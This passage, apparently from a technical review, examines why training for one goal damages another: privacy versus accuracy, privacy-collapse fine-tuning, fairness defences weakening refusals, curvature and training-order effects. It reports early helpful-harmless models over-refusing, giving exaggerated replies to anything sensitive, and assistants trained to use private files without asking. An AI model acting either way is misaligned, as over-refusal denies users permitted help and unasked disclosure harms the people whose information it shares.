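Real classes consist of many subgroups, such as bird species photographed from different angles, many of them rare. In a dataset of n examples, some subgroups will appear exactly once. If such a subgroup makes up about 1/n of all cases, memorising its one example will improve predictions on similar cases later. If it is far rarer than that, memorising the example barely improves accuracy. A learning algorithm cannot distinguish these two cases from a single example, so the best strategy is to memorise the example in both. The same applies to some wrong labels. *SoK* (2023), a review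 of research on memorisation, notes that mislabelled examples look statistically the same during training as useful examples from rare groups.

Feldman's main result puts a price on each example the model fails to fit:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subgroup that appeared exactly once. Feldman works out a case with n = 50,000 examples and 50,000 subgroups, where the frequency of the i-th most common subgroup is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, a model that guesses on these examples gets nine in ten wrong, so its extra error is about 0.47 × 0.17 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points. The lowest achievable error is about 15%.

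A differentially private model cannot memorise in this sense if ε is small. If the model would get a record right 10% of the time without training on it, then at ε = 1, training on it can raise that to at most 27% (plus δ). Feldman cites results in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. His theory also explains why accuracy falls more for less common groups of people in a dataset.

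The theorem covers only mistakes on rare examples, so a model that can work out a rare label from the rest of the data loses less accuracy. The loss also depends on the size of the dataset, because τ₁ is negligible if no subgroups have frequencies near 1/n. More data can therefore remove the loss when the number of subgroups is limited, whereas it could not change the limit in the Tsipras theorem. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets. The loss might also be larger than Feldman's model implies, since *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples also help a model deal with new combinations of features.

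Feldman's result is good evidence that privacy inherently reduces accuracy on data of this kind. Like the Tsipras theorem, though, it describes a conflict in both directions, since training that gets close to the lowest achievable error cannot also preserve privacy.

### The cost for language models

*VaultGemma* (2025) shows most clearly how much accuracy is lost to differential privacy at scale. Google trained this 1-billion-parameter language model with differential privacy from the start, on the data it had used for its Gemma 2 models. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The table compares its scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, a newer Google model without the guarantee, and of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

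| Model | ARC-Easy (school science) | HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | SIQA (social situations) | TriviaQA (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8 | 39.1 | 46.2 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 71.3 | 61.0 | 49.3 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.1 | 47.9 | – | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma team says the model's utility is comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. The largest gap to Gemma 3 is on factual questions, as one would expect from Feldman's argument, since many facts appear only a few times in the training text. But VaultGemma also used the older Gemma 2 architecture and training recipe, so private training may not account for the whole gap.

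The team tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens (pieces of words) from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, exact or approximate, and some in every non-private Gemma model. The formal guarantee covers only a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, but Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. For seven copies of a sequence, the standard calculation multiplies ε by seven, from 2 to 14, which makes the guarantee almost meaningless.

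In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how to spend a fixed amount of computation under a privacy guarantee. They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and with 18 levels of noise. For a given amount of computation, the best model size was typically at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without it. Well-chosen settings achieved similar privacy and utility to baseline settings with 5 to 100 times less computation. Many private models have therefore been well inside the Pareto front, so some of their lost accuracy was avoidable.

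### Does training for utility weaken privacy?

The guarantee depends on the batch size, the number of records, the noise and the number of steps, but not on how good the model is. Developers can therefore improve the architecture or start from a better pretrained model without changing ε.

Larger batches also help, up to a point. A larger batch includes each record more often, so σ may have to rise to keep ε fixed, but the noise in the average gradient is σC/B. With small batches σ barely needs to rise, and the noise falls as B grows. With large batches, by the theorem of Abadi and colleagues, a sufficient σ is proportional to

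(B/N) × √(T log(1/δ)) / ε

where T is the number of steps. Dividing by B cancels the batch size, leaving noise that depends only on N, T, δ, ε and C. This fits a finding by McKenna and colleagues that extra computation sometimes barely improves a private model unless the privacy budget or the dataset grows too. VaultGemma used batches of about 518,000 sequences, or some 530 million tokens.

Training for utility does not affect the privacy guarantee, but only because developers hold ε constant. This is a property of the method and is weak evidence of how the two goals relate. If developers can change ε, the tradeoff returns, because they can raise accuracy by adding less noise, which weakens the guarantee.

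Differentially private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning records. The VaultGemma team point out that a model may already have memorised personal information during ordinary pretraining, and that private fine-tuning does not erase it. Better pretraining improves utility, but it may also reduce privacy for the people in the pretraining data, and the reported ε does not cover that loss.

Most models have no privacy guarantee, and for them the evidence that privacy reduces accuracy is mixed. Feldman proves that a model's average memorisation equals the gap between its accuracy on training data and on new data, apart from a usually tiny difference. A classifier with 100% accuracy on its training data and 80% on new data has an average memorisation of about 20 points. Reducing overfitting narrows this gap and can improve both utility and resistance to membership inference. However, the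 average can be low even when the model has memorised a few records completely.

Greater capacity may weaken privacy because, as Abadi and colleagues warn, it may let neural networks encode fine details of some training data. But memorisation need not rise with capability. It fell with each generation of Gemma, which the VaultGemma team attribute to changes in architecture and training. Better training for utility can therefore preserve or even improve this kind of privacy, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

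### Helpfulness and discretion

An assistant can also violate privacy by passing on information it legitimately has, such as mentioning a user's illness in an email to a colleague. Contextual privacy is the ability to judge when sharing is appropriate. Differential privacy does not prevent these disclosures, because it protects training data, and this information comes from the user's files or earlier conversations.

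In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found that harmless-looking fine-tuning can severely damage this ability. They wrote 3,000 office requests, each with two responses that completed the task equally well. In one response the assistant asked before looking through emails or files, and in the other it used whatever it judged relevant without asking. They fine-tuned copies of the same models on each set of responses, then tested them on PrivacyLens, a benchmark of 493 scenarios about sharing sensitive information. Accuracy fell by an average of 70.2% of its original value in the models that learned not to ask, and by less than 1.5% in those that learned to ask.

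Ordinary public datasets had smaller but still substantial effects. These are the relative changes in PrivacyLens accuracy for two OpenAI models:

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional conversations | −24.3% | −20.4% |
| Customer support | −17.1% | −18.9% |
| Code that prints internal variables | −20.2% | −18.8% |

Fine-tuning on school maths problems lowered accuracy by only 1.7%. After training on the emotional and support conversations, scores on a test of resistance to harmful tasks changed by at most 2% and general knowledge did not decline, so standard tests would have missed the problem.

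These results are strong evidence that training for utility can damage privacy. They don't show that helpfulness itself causes the damage, since both sets of office responses were equally useful but differed in what they taught the model about permission. This favours the explanation based on training data. Removing the 10% of emotional conversations that pushed the model's internal activations furthest from privacy-preserving behaviour reduced the loss from 24.3% to 14.9% in GPT-4o mini. Goel and colleagues did not test whether training for contextual privacy reduces helpfulness, so we don't know whether the tradeoff runs in only one direction.

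### Fairness defences and privacy defences

Meng and colleagues have since expanded their study of how a defence against one risk changes others, and renamed it *One Risk Down, Another Up*. Their method, CrossRiskEval, scores each model on nine measures of safety, fairness and privacy. The three privacy measures are how far the model's judgements about sharing information differ from people's, how often it fails to refuse requests that violate privacy, and how often it reveals real email addresses from a public collection of emails.

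They run the original and the defended model five times each with matching random seeds, then use a paired t-test to check whether the average change is larger than chance would explain. A significant rise in another risk counts as a conflict, a significant fall as a synergy, and anything else as inconclusive. To keep tiny scores from producing huge percentage changes, they leave out comparisons in which the original risk was at most 0.05 and changed by less than 0.05. They report 83 conflicts and 45 synergies in 166 comparisons across 32 defended models.

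The asymmetry between fairness and privacy appeared in the more controlled half of the study, which applied two fairness defences and two privacy defences to the same three small models.

| Defence and affected risk | Comparisons | Conflicts | Synergies | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness defence, effect on privacy | 17 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| Privacy defence, effect on fairness | 15 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

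The count of 14 conflicts is probably too high. In three of them, the reported variation between runs is too large for a paired t-test on five runs to reach significance, even if the original and defended scores were perfectly correlated. For example, email leakage in Gemma-2-2B rose from 0.52 to 0.62 under one fairness defence, but the original model's score had a standard deviation of 0.26. Removing these three would leave 11 conflicts out of 17, which is still a clear imbalance.

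Some of the remaining effects are large. After Task Vector, a fairness defence that edits a model's weights directly, Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 78% of privacy-violating requests, up from 46%, and Gemma-2-2B failed to refuse 26%, up from 2%. Gemma also failed to refuse 30% of harmful instructions, up from 19%. The defence may therefore have weakened refusals in general, in which case the damage has little to do with fairness or privacy specifically.

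The asymmetry may well come from comparing different kinds of defence. Both privacy defences were unlearning methods, which train a model to lose particular knowledge, and neither was used as a fairness defence. The two also had different effects despite sharing a goal. In Llama-3.2-1B, one raised failures to refuse harmful instructions from 37% to 50%, while the other lowered them to 34%. A fair test would use the same method for both goals and match the size of the improvement on each. Meng and colleagues did compare four defences with ordinary fine-tuning on maths problems, using the same number of steps and learning rate. The maths training raised the affected risk less than the defence did in two cases and lowered it in the other two. General damage from fine-tuning is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison does not separate the effect of a defence's goal from that of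 its method.

The other half of the study, which tested models released by other researchers, gives more reason for doubt because a privacy defence did make fairness worse there. The one model with differential privacy, a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned at ε = 8, agreed with stereotypes more often than a model fine-tuned the same way without privacy (16.2% against 13.6%). It also failed to refuse a larger share of questions built on stereotypes (72.0% against 53.7%).

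Meng and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They ranked neurons by their influence on each risk, then raised and lowered the activation of those that ranked highly for both. They called a neuron conflict-entangled if changing its activation reduced one risk while increasing the other, and they found between 30 and 185 such neurons in each of seven cases. In the five cases where a defence had increased another risk, resetting these neurons to their original activations reversed 21.5% to 94.8% of the increase in a simplified measure of that risk. Resetting similar neurons chosen at random reversed almost none of it. When they repeated the defence training with the weights of the conflict-entangled neurons frozen, the added risk fell by at least 35% in all five cases, and the defences still met their targets.

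This is good evidence that shared neurons account for part of the damage, but they cannot explain why the damage runs mostly one way. The neurons were identified in the original model, before any defence was applied, so the overlap between two risks is the same in both directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, fairness and privacy shared 82 conflict-entangled neurons, yet the fairness defence raised the privacy risk by 19.6%, while the privacy defence raised the fairness risk by only 1.5%. The difference must come from something else, such as how much each defence changed those neurons.

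## The view that curvature and training order cause the asymmetry

The overlap in neurons between two risks is the same in both directions, and gradients are similarly symmetric. In the first small steps of ordinary training, training for goal A changes the loss on goal B by as much as training for B changes the loss on A. If the training process causes one-directional tradeoffs, something in it must break this symmetry.

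### Small steps do equal damage

The gradient of a loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of the rise. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two losses at the model's current parameters θ. One step of plain gradient descent on A moves the parameters by −ηg_A, where η is the step size. To first order, the losses then change as follows:

change in L_B after a step on A ≈ −η g_A · g_B

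change in L_A after a step on B ≈ −η g_B · g_A

When two losses are trained with small, equal steps of plain gradient descent, a step on either one changes the other by the same amount, because the dot product of their gradients is the same in either order. If the gradients conflict, the dot product is negative and each step raises the other loss, so these steps cannot produce a one-directional tradeoff in raw loss.

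For example, suppose a model has a single parameter x. The loss on A is L_A = 5x², which is lowest at x = 0, and the loss on B is L_B = ½(x − 1)², which is lowest at x = 1. At x = 0.5, their gradients are 5 and −0.5. With a step size of 0.01, a step on A moves x to 0.45 and raises the loss on B by 0.0263. A step on B moves x only to 0.505 but raises the loss on A by 0.0251. The step on A is ten times longer, but the loss on B is ten times less steep, so the damage is almost the same.

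Unequal step sizes break the symmetry, since doubling the step size for A doubles its effect on B. Optimizers that rescale each goal's gradient differently also break it. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. In an idealised version where every step has length 0.01, the step on A would raise the loss on B by about 0.005, while the step on B would raise the loss on A by about 0.05. Long training breaks the symmetry too, because the two runs soon reach different points with different gradients. The losses may also curve differently, which matters even over a few steps of equal size.

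Reporting relative changes can create an asymmetry here too. In multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, define the affinity of task i onto task j as

1 − (loss on j after a step on i) / (loss on j before it)

In the one-parameter example, the affinity of A onto B is −0.21 and that of B onto A is −0.02, although the raw changes in loss are nearly equal. The loss on B starts at 0.125 and the loss on A at 1.25, so the same rise is a much larger share of the loss on B. *Measuring and Harnessing Transference in Multi-Task Learning* (Fifty, Amid and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, shows that in general, to first order, the affinity is the dot product of the gradients divided by the affected task's own loss. For tiny steps, this division therefore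 produces all of the asymmetry. The measure is still useful, since grouping tasks by affinity gave a test loss 10.0% lower than training all the tasks together on a large collection of indoor photographs.

Full training runs can produce asymmetries that no local measure of this kind captures. In *Enabling Asymmetric Knowledge Transfer in Multi-Task Learning with Self-Auxiliaries*, Graffeuille, Koh and colleagues (2024) trained one network to estimate depth, label objects and estimate which way surfaces face. As the tasks shared more layers, depth estimates and object labels improved, but estimates of surface direction got worse. The angle between two gradients cannot represent this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. The researchers then added copies of the surface-direction task that trained the other tasks' separate layers. This kept the benefits for depth and object labels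 without harming surface direction, as long as the tasks shared no more than three layers. The network's design was therefore partly responsible for the damage. However, these experiments compare joint training with separate training, so they don't measure cross-effects from a common starting model.

### Why a well-trained goal is easy to damage

The first-order formula treats each loss as a straight slope. The next term accounts for curvature, which the Hessian matrix H describes by giving the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move:

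change in L_B after a step on A ≈ −η g_A · g_B + ½η² g_Aᵀ H_B g_A

change in L_A after a step on B ≈ −η g_A · g_B + ½η² g_Bᵀ H_A g_B

The new terms can differ even though the first terms are still equal. Each new term depends on the curvature of the affected loss in the direction of the step and on the square of the step's length. In the one-parameter example at x = 0.5, the new terms are 0.00125 and 0.000125, and the gap between them accounts for the whole difference between the two rises in loss.

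With small steps, these terms are normally much smaller than the first. But once a model is well trained for A, g_A is close to zero and the first term disappears. Another step on A then barely moves the model, so it hardly affects B. A step on B can still be long, and it raises the loss on A by about ½η² g_Bᵀ H_A g_B, which cannot be negative at a minimum of A's loss. If an experiment starts from a model already at its best on A, training for B will therefore seem to damage A while the reverse does not, whatever the goals are. Because this result depends on where training started, it is weak evidence that the asymmetry comes from the goals themselves.

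After many steps on B have moved the parameters by a total of δ, the damage to A is approximately

g_A · δ + ½ δᵀ H_A δ

where g_A and H_A are the values at the end of A's training. If g_A is zero, moving twice as far does four times the damage.

Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured the slope and curvature terms in small image classifiers that learned one two-class task and then another. In three setups, the networks averaged 97% to 99% accuracy on each task when trained on it alone. When they moved on to the new task, the old task's gradient was 2% to 7% as long as the new one's, and after 20 steps curvature accounted for 65% to 90% of the estimated damage. A fourth network averaged only 78% accuracy. In the setting where it forgot slowly, the old task's gradient was 94% as long as the new one's, and slope accounted for 57% of the damage. Curvature therefore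 causes most of the damage when the first goal has been learned well, but slope can cause most of it when that goal is only half learned.

Other work also links curvature to forgetting, but shows why the approximation can fail. According to *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), Mirzadeh and colleagues derived a limit on forgetting that is proportional to the curvature of the loss, and experiments supported the link. The limit becomes meaningless if the parameters move far, although curvature and forgetting still rose together in networks whose parameters did. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that pretraining methods that favour flat regions of the loss can improve the tradeoff between learning new material and forgetting old material. According to the paper, however, such methods can reduce a model's total curvature without reducing it in the direction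 that fine-tuning will take. A single measure of the sharpness of one goal's loss may therefore be a poor predictor of how much training for another goal will damage it.

### The example over a whole training run

Sharp curvature makes a goal easy to damage, but it also produces large gradients, so training for that goal changes the model quickly and can overwrite a goal with a flatter loss in a few steps.

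In the one-parameter example, suppose the first stage of training reaches its optimum and the second lasts 50 steps. If A comes first, x starts the second stage at 0, and 50 steps on B move it to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.395. The loss on A rises from 0 to 0.78, compared with 5 at B's optimum, so (5 − 0.78) / 5, or about 84%, of the gain on A remains. If B comes first, x starts the second stage at 1, and 50 steps on A move it to 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.005. The loss on B rises from 0 to 0.495, compared with 0.5 at A's optimum, so only about 1% of the gain on B remains.

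This is persistence as defined earlier, with each single-goal model trained to its optimum. The damage to A is larger in raw loss (0.78 against 0.495), yet A keeps far more of its gain. Bhandari and colleagues similarly found that verbosity suffered the larger cross-effect but persisted better than coherence. Verbosity training also moved its own score much further, as training on A does here, but the cause may not be the same.

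The example is only an illustration, and its asymmetry comes from a trivial difference in scale, since L_A is ½x² multiplied by ten. In plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as multiplying the step size for L_A by ten. Without the factor of ten, the two losses would be mirror images and each goal would keep 84%. With it, A still keeps 84%, because how much it keeps depends on how fast training on B moves the model, but B keeps only 1%.

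| Losses and steps | A keeps | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| L_A = ½x², plain gradient descent | 84% | 84% |
| L_A = 5x², plain gradient descent | 84% | 1% |
| L_A = 5x², every step of length 0.01 | 75% | 75% |

The last row uses the idealised version of Adam, in which the step size does not depend on the size of the gradient. Fifty steps then move x by 0.5 in either order, and the asymmetry in persistence disappears. Adam largely cancels differences in the overall scale of two losses, so scale alone is a weak explanation for why one goal persists more than another under Adam. Differences in the shape of the losses, such as sharp curvature in some directions but not others, could still matter.

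Curvature also affects how quickly a model recovers. After the 50 steps on B, plain gradient descent on A takes 11 steps to remove nine-tenths of the increase in A's loss, whereas B takes 115 steps to recover by the same fraction after the 50 steps on A. A goal that is quick to damage may therefore also be quick to relearn, which a test taken immediately after the second stage would not show.

### Why the order of two steps matters

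Order matters because the model takes its second step from a place to which the first has already moved it, so the second gradient has changed slightly. For a small first step on A, the change in B's gradient is approximately −ηH_B g_A. The two orders therefore lead to these parameters:

A then B: θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A

B then A: θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_A g_B

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

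η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

plus terms of order η³. The expression in brackets is the Lie bracket of the two goals' training directions. In the example, the curvatures are 10 for A and 1 for B, so the bracket is 1 × 10x − 10 × (x − 1), which equals 10 for every x. With a step size of 0.01, the two orders end 0.0001 × 10, or 0.001, apart. Starting from x = 0.5, they reach 0.4555 and 0.4545.

Multiplying the difference in parameters by the slope of a goal's loss shows which order is better for that goal. Training A first, rather than B, leaves the loss on A 0.0046 higher and the loss on B 0.0005 lower, so each loss is lower here when its goal is trained last. But with many parameters, the bracket can point in a direction that lowers both losses, making one order better for both goals.

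Swapping the labels A and B only reverses the bracket's sign, so its size does not measure which goal is more fragile. An order effect alone is therefore not evidence of a one-directional tradeoff. The two are more closely related after A has been learned well. A's gradient is then nearly zero, and the bracket reduces to −H_A g_B, which depends on the same curvature that makes A vulnerable to training on B.

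Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, derived the bracket as a correction needed when two successive training steps are approximated by a smooth path. Without the bracket, the steps would approximately follow a path that lowers both losses and favours regions where their gradients are small. The bracket can push the model off this path, so Dherin conjectured, without reporting experiments, that it might be linked to catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new.

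The formula is accurate for real language models. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, compared its predictions with the measured gap between the two training orders in seven models that had already learned a mixture of tasks. When both calculations used the same batches of data, the median ratio of measured to predicted gap was 1.002. The step size at which the gap reached a tenth of the total movement varied by a factor of about 1,000 across models and pairs of tasks. Within a single model, changing the pair could change the predicted sensitivity to order by a factor of 15, so there is no general step size below which order stops mattering.

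### Predicting which order is better

The bracket would be more useful if it could predict the better order before anyone trained the model both ways. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) tested this with two sources of training data and a third dataset for measuring the loss. The method computes the bracket in the starting model and multiplies it by the slope of the target loss at θ − η(g_A + g_B), the point that both orders approximately reach. In the one-parameter example, using this slope gives the exact gap of 0.00455 in A's loss, while using the slope at the starting point gives 0.005.

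For each combination of two sources and a target, Sweeney trained the model in both orders and checked whether the method had picked the order with the lower target loss. The first test used categories of instructions, such as summarisation, for supervised fine-tuning, and the second used sources of preference data for DPO. Both used Qwen2.5-1.5B and plain gradient descent.

| Training | Combinations | Correct after 1 step per source | Correct after 20 steps per source |
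|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 480 | 98.1% | 73.1% |
| DPO | 356 | 98.9% | 72.2% |

Guessing would be right about half the time. In the 20-step tests, the prediction came from the starting model, so the fall in accuracy reflects how quickly that model's geometry becomes outdated. In a larger test on Llama-3.2-1B, with ordinary text from different domains, accuracy was 93.0% after one step, 81.5% after 20 and 65.3% after 50. Curvature improved the predictions. In a smaller run, the bracket was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the simpler rule of finishing with the source whose gradient better matched the target's.

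These results are good evidence that the bracket governs the order effect over short runs, but the runs are much shorter than normal fine-tuning. The main language-model tests also trained only two weight matrices in the final layer, about 1% to 2% of the parameters. Training the same two matrices in each of eight layers of Llama-3.2-1B gave an accuracy of 80.9%. The effects were small. With a step size of 0.001, swapping the order of one training step on each source changed that model's target loss by about 0.0003 on average. None of the tests used harmlessness and helpfulness as the competing goals.

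Predictions can fail completely on fresh data. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko estimated the bracket on one sample, trained on a second and measured the losses on a third. The predicted and actual directions between the two endpoints had a median cosine similarity of 0.043, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When they used the same data for estimation and training, the similarity was 0.9987. With separate samples, the predicted changes in loss were also far less accurate than a prediction of no change. The test was flawed because the planned step size fell outside the permitted range in 73 of 120 cases, but the predictions failed in the other 47 cases too.

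Sweeney's method had an easier task because it only had to predict which order was better, not by how much. It also measured the target loss on held-out data, so it was not simply recovering a result from the same examples. The two studies used different tasks, trainable parameters and starting models, and no experiment has isolated the reason for their disagreement. Until one does, the bracket is more useful for explaining an order effect that researchers have already measured than for choosing the order of long training stages.

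The order of training can be detected in a model's weights. In *Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026), two models each took one training step on each of two data sources, in opposite orders. An analyst who had both final models and knew the sources could tell which order had produced which model in 92% of cases, against 50% by chance. Further training weakened the signal. Part of the order effect was concentrated in a few tokens. In supervised fine-tuning of Qwen-3-4B, giving less weight to the ten tokens with the largest predicted contribution reduced the loss gap between the orders by a median of 32%. Giving less weight to similarly frequent tokens with negligible predicted contributions made almost no difference.

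### Predicting how much a network forgets

To test Dherin's conjecture, Kwapong divided each of three standard image collections into five two-class tasks and trained small networks on every ordered pair, with five random seeds, for a total of 100 runs per setup. Kwapong measured forgetting as the rise in the first task's loss during training on the second. Across runs, this rise was almost perfectly correlated with the gap in the first task's loss between the two training orders (rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00). Kwapong notes that this is close to true by construction, because a network trained in the reverse order finishes with that task and usually ends near its best performance on it.

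Kwapong also tested a harder question, whether the bracket can predict forgetting early. When training on A ended, Kwapong stored A's gradient and the 20 directions of greatest curvature, then discarded the data. Kwapong used this summary to estimate the bracket's length during the first 20 steps on B, and compared the estimate with the penalty from elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a common method for reducing forgetting. The penalty adds up how far each parameter has moved, giving more weight to parameters that mattered to the old task.

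The table gives the rank correlation of each signal with later forgetting, where 1 means the signal ranks the runs perfectly. Forgetting was slow when each task had its own outputs and fast when all the tasks shared the same two outputs. CIFAR-10 appears twice because two networks were trained on it. One received features from a pretrained image model and learned the tasks well, while the other learned directly from the images and learned the tasks poorly.

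| Setup | Slow forgetting: bracket | Slow forgetting: EWC | Fast forgetting: bracket | Fast forgetting: EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Clothing | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, well learned | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10, half learned | −0.12 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The bracket is the better signal when the network has learned the first task well and forgets it slowly. When forgetting is fast, the parameters soon move so far from where the summary was made that it no longer describes the loss around them. Storing 50 or 100 directions instead of 20 barely helped. On the half-learned task, even a bracket computed with the old data failed. When forgetting was slow, it probably failed because slope did more of the damage than curvature, as noted above. The failure when forgetting was fast remains unexplained, because curvature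 still did most of the damage there.

The term H_A g_B, the effect of A's curvature on a step toward B, accounted for most of the bracket's usefulness. In slow forgetting on the well-learned tasks, this term alone had correlations of 0.71 to 0.79, compared with 0.67 to 0.82 for the full bracket in the same runs. This result supports the curvature explanation more directly than the order effect does, because the term describes how a step on B affects A without comparing it with the reverse order.

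In sequences of five tasks with slow forgetting, the bracket did better than EWC on the digits and the well-learned CIFAR-10 tasks, and about equally well on clothing. But a direct estimate of damage, using the stored slope and curvature, beat the bracket on digits (0.71 against 0.58) and clothing (0.57 against 0.27). Slow forgetting also mattered little in practice, lowering the well-trained networks' accuracy by only about one percentage point on average. All the networks were tiny by the standards of language models. Kwapong trained every pair in both orders but did not examine whether the task with the sharper curvature was damaged more, as the curvature explanation of one-directional tradeoffs requires.

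### Momentum changes the result

The bracket is derived for plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with optimizers whose updates also depend on earlier gradients. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) reports that this dependence makes the order effect proportional to η instead of η². The order effect can therefore be much larger than the bracket term when η is small.

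The simplest case is momentum, in which the optimizer keeps a running average m of the gradients:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g, then θ ← θ − ηm

Starting with m = 0, after one step on each goal the first gradient has moved the parameters twice and the second only once. The gap between A then B and B then A is approximately

−ηβ(1 − β)(g_A − g_B)

In the one-parameter example with x = 0.5, adding momentum at the common value β = 0.9 makes the gap between the two training orders about five times larger and reverses it. Training on A then B ends 0.0049 to the left of training on B then A, whereas under plain gradient descent it ended 0.001 to the right. The gap also depends on when training stops, because part of the second gradient remains in the momentum term and would still move the model if training continued. In a run of 16 steps, the first gradient has a weight of 0.815 in the final position and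 the last has 0.100.

The bracket's high accuracy under plain gradient descent does not carry over to the usual way of training language models, which seriously limits it as an explanation for alignment results. When Sweeney tested the plain bracket on Llama-3.2-1B with AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, it correctly predicted the better order 47.7% of the time after 5 steps per source, 57.1% after 20 and 46.7% after 50. A version that accounted for the optimizer's memory reached 59.6% after 10 steps.

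Order effects from memory can also be mistaken for a difference between two training mixtures. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on equal parts maths and code, and on a 70/30 mixture, with 25 random orders of each. Comparing one run from each mixture contradicted the average result 16.5% of the time at the lowest learning rate and 43.7% of the time at the highest. The differences in loss were small. A small asymmetry found with one random seed, such as the 0.005 change in coherence after verbosity training, could also change sign if the data were in a different order.

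Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, examined how the Adam optimizer's memory contributes to the damage. In 18 runs, they trained three small language models to classify sentiment and then to classify news topics. During the second stage, the probability of giving any of the sentiment answers fell in every run, but in 16 runs the models became better at distinguishing between those answers. In three runs of one model, accuracy on the old task fell to zero when any word could be the answer, but stayed between 63% and 81% when the choice was limited to the old answers. Much of the apparent loss of ability came from the models becoming less likely to use the old labels.

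The researchers then split each update in 13 runs into the part from the current gradient and the part from stored gradients. Over the second stage, the stored gradients pushed probability away from the old answers in all 13, while the current gradient pushed it back. The harmful push came mainly from older gradients of the new task, computed when the model had different weights. Clearing the stored gradients, with the length of the first altered step held fixed, had mixed immediate effects but lowered the final loss on the old task in longer runs, so the stored gradients were a cause of the forgetting.

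Most of the large increases in loss examined followed the slope at the start of the update, and curvature within the update made some of them worse. This is compatible with the curvature explanation. The loss for a well-trained goal has almost no slope at first, but curvature creates one as training for another goal moves the model away from the minimum of that loss. Later steps can then increase the loss mostly through that slope.

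## The view that the data and the strength of their signal cause the asymmetry

Slope and curvature are properties of a loss, which researchers can only compute on particular examples. A "harmlessness loss" is the loss on one set of comparisons collected in one way. The loss on another set might have a different slope and curvature, and training on that set might affect helpfulness differently. If so, many one-directional tradeoffs result from the datasets used rather than from the goals themselves.

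### A dataset that rewarded refusal

The best-known data for these two goals come from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. They asked crowdworkers to chat with language models and choose between two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness conversations, workers asked for help and chose the better response. In the harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which the researchers then treated as the rejected one. Each conversation continued from the worker's choice, so the helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, while the harmlessness conversations tended to get worse.

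Early models trained on these data gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that the training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. The models' harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range.

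The researchers partly blamed how they had collected the data. After the first turn, the comparisons showed models what to avoid but not how to give a sophisticated reply to a harmful request, such as explaining the harm and trying to talk the user out of it. A flat refusal was probably enough for a very good score. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem, and the researchers advised others to have workers choose the best response instead. That is hard to do, because workers in an early trial got confused when they had to both provoke harm and pick the least harmful reply. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two ways of collecting data have not been compared.

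The same study suggests that much of the conflict is avoidable. Reward models trained on only one kind of comparison scored far below chance on the other, but models trained on a mixture learned both, and larger models learned them more easily. When the researchers multiplied the weight on the harmlessness loss by ten, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. A large model can apparently tell the two kinds of conversation apart and apply a different standard to each.

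### The same two goals in different data

Bhandari and colleagues come closest to testing the data view because two of their four datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, cover the same pair of goals. In PKU-SafeRLHF, many of the harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer. The other two datasets are HelpSteer2, the source of the coherence and verbosity example, and UltraFeedback, in which an AI model rated responses for qualities such as honesty and instruction following. The table shows how training for one goal affected the goal trained before it. Accuracy again compares the trained model with the original, so 50% means no change.

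| Dataset | First goal, then second | First goal's margin, before and after second stage | First goal's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
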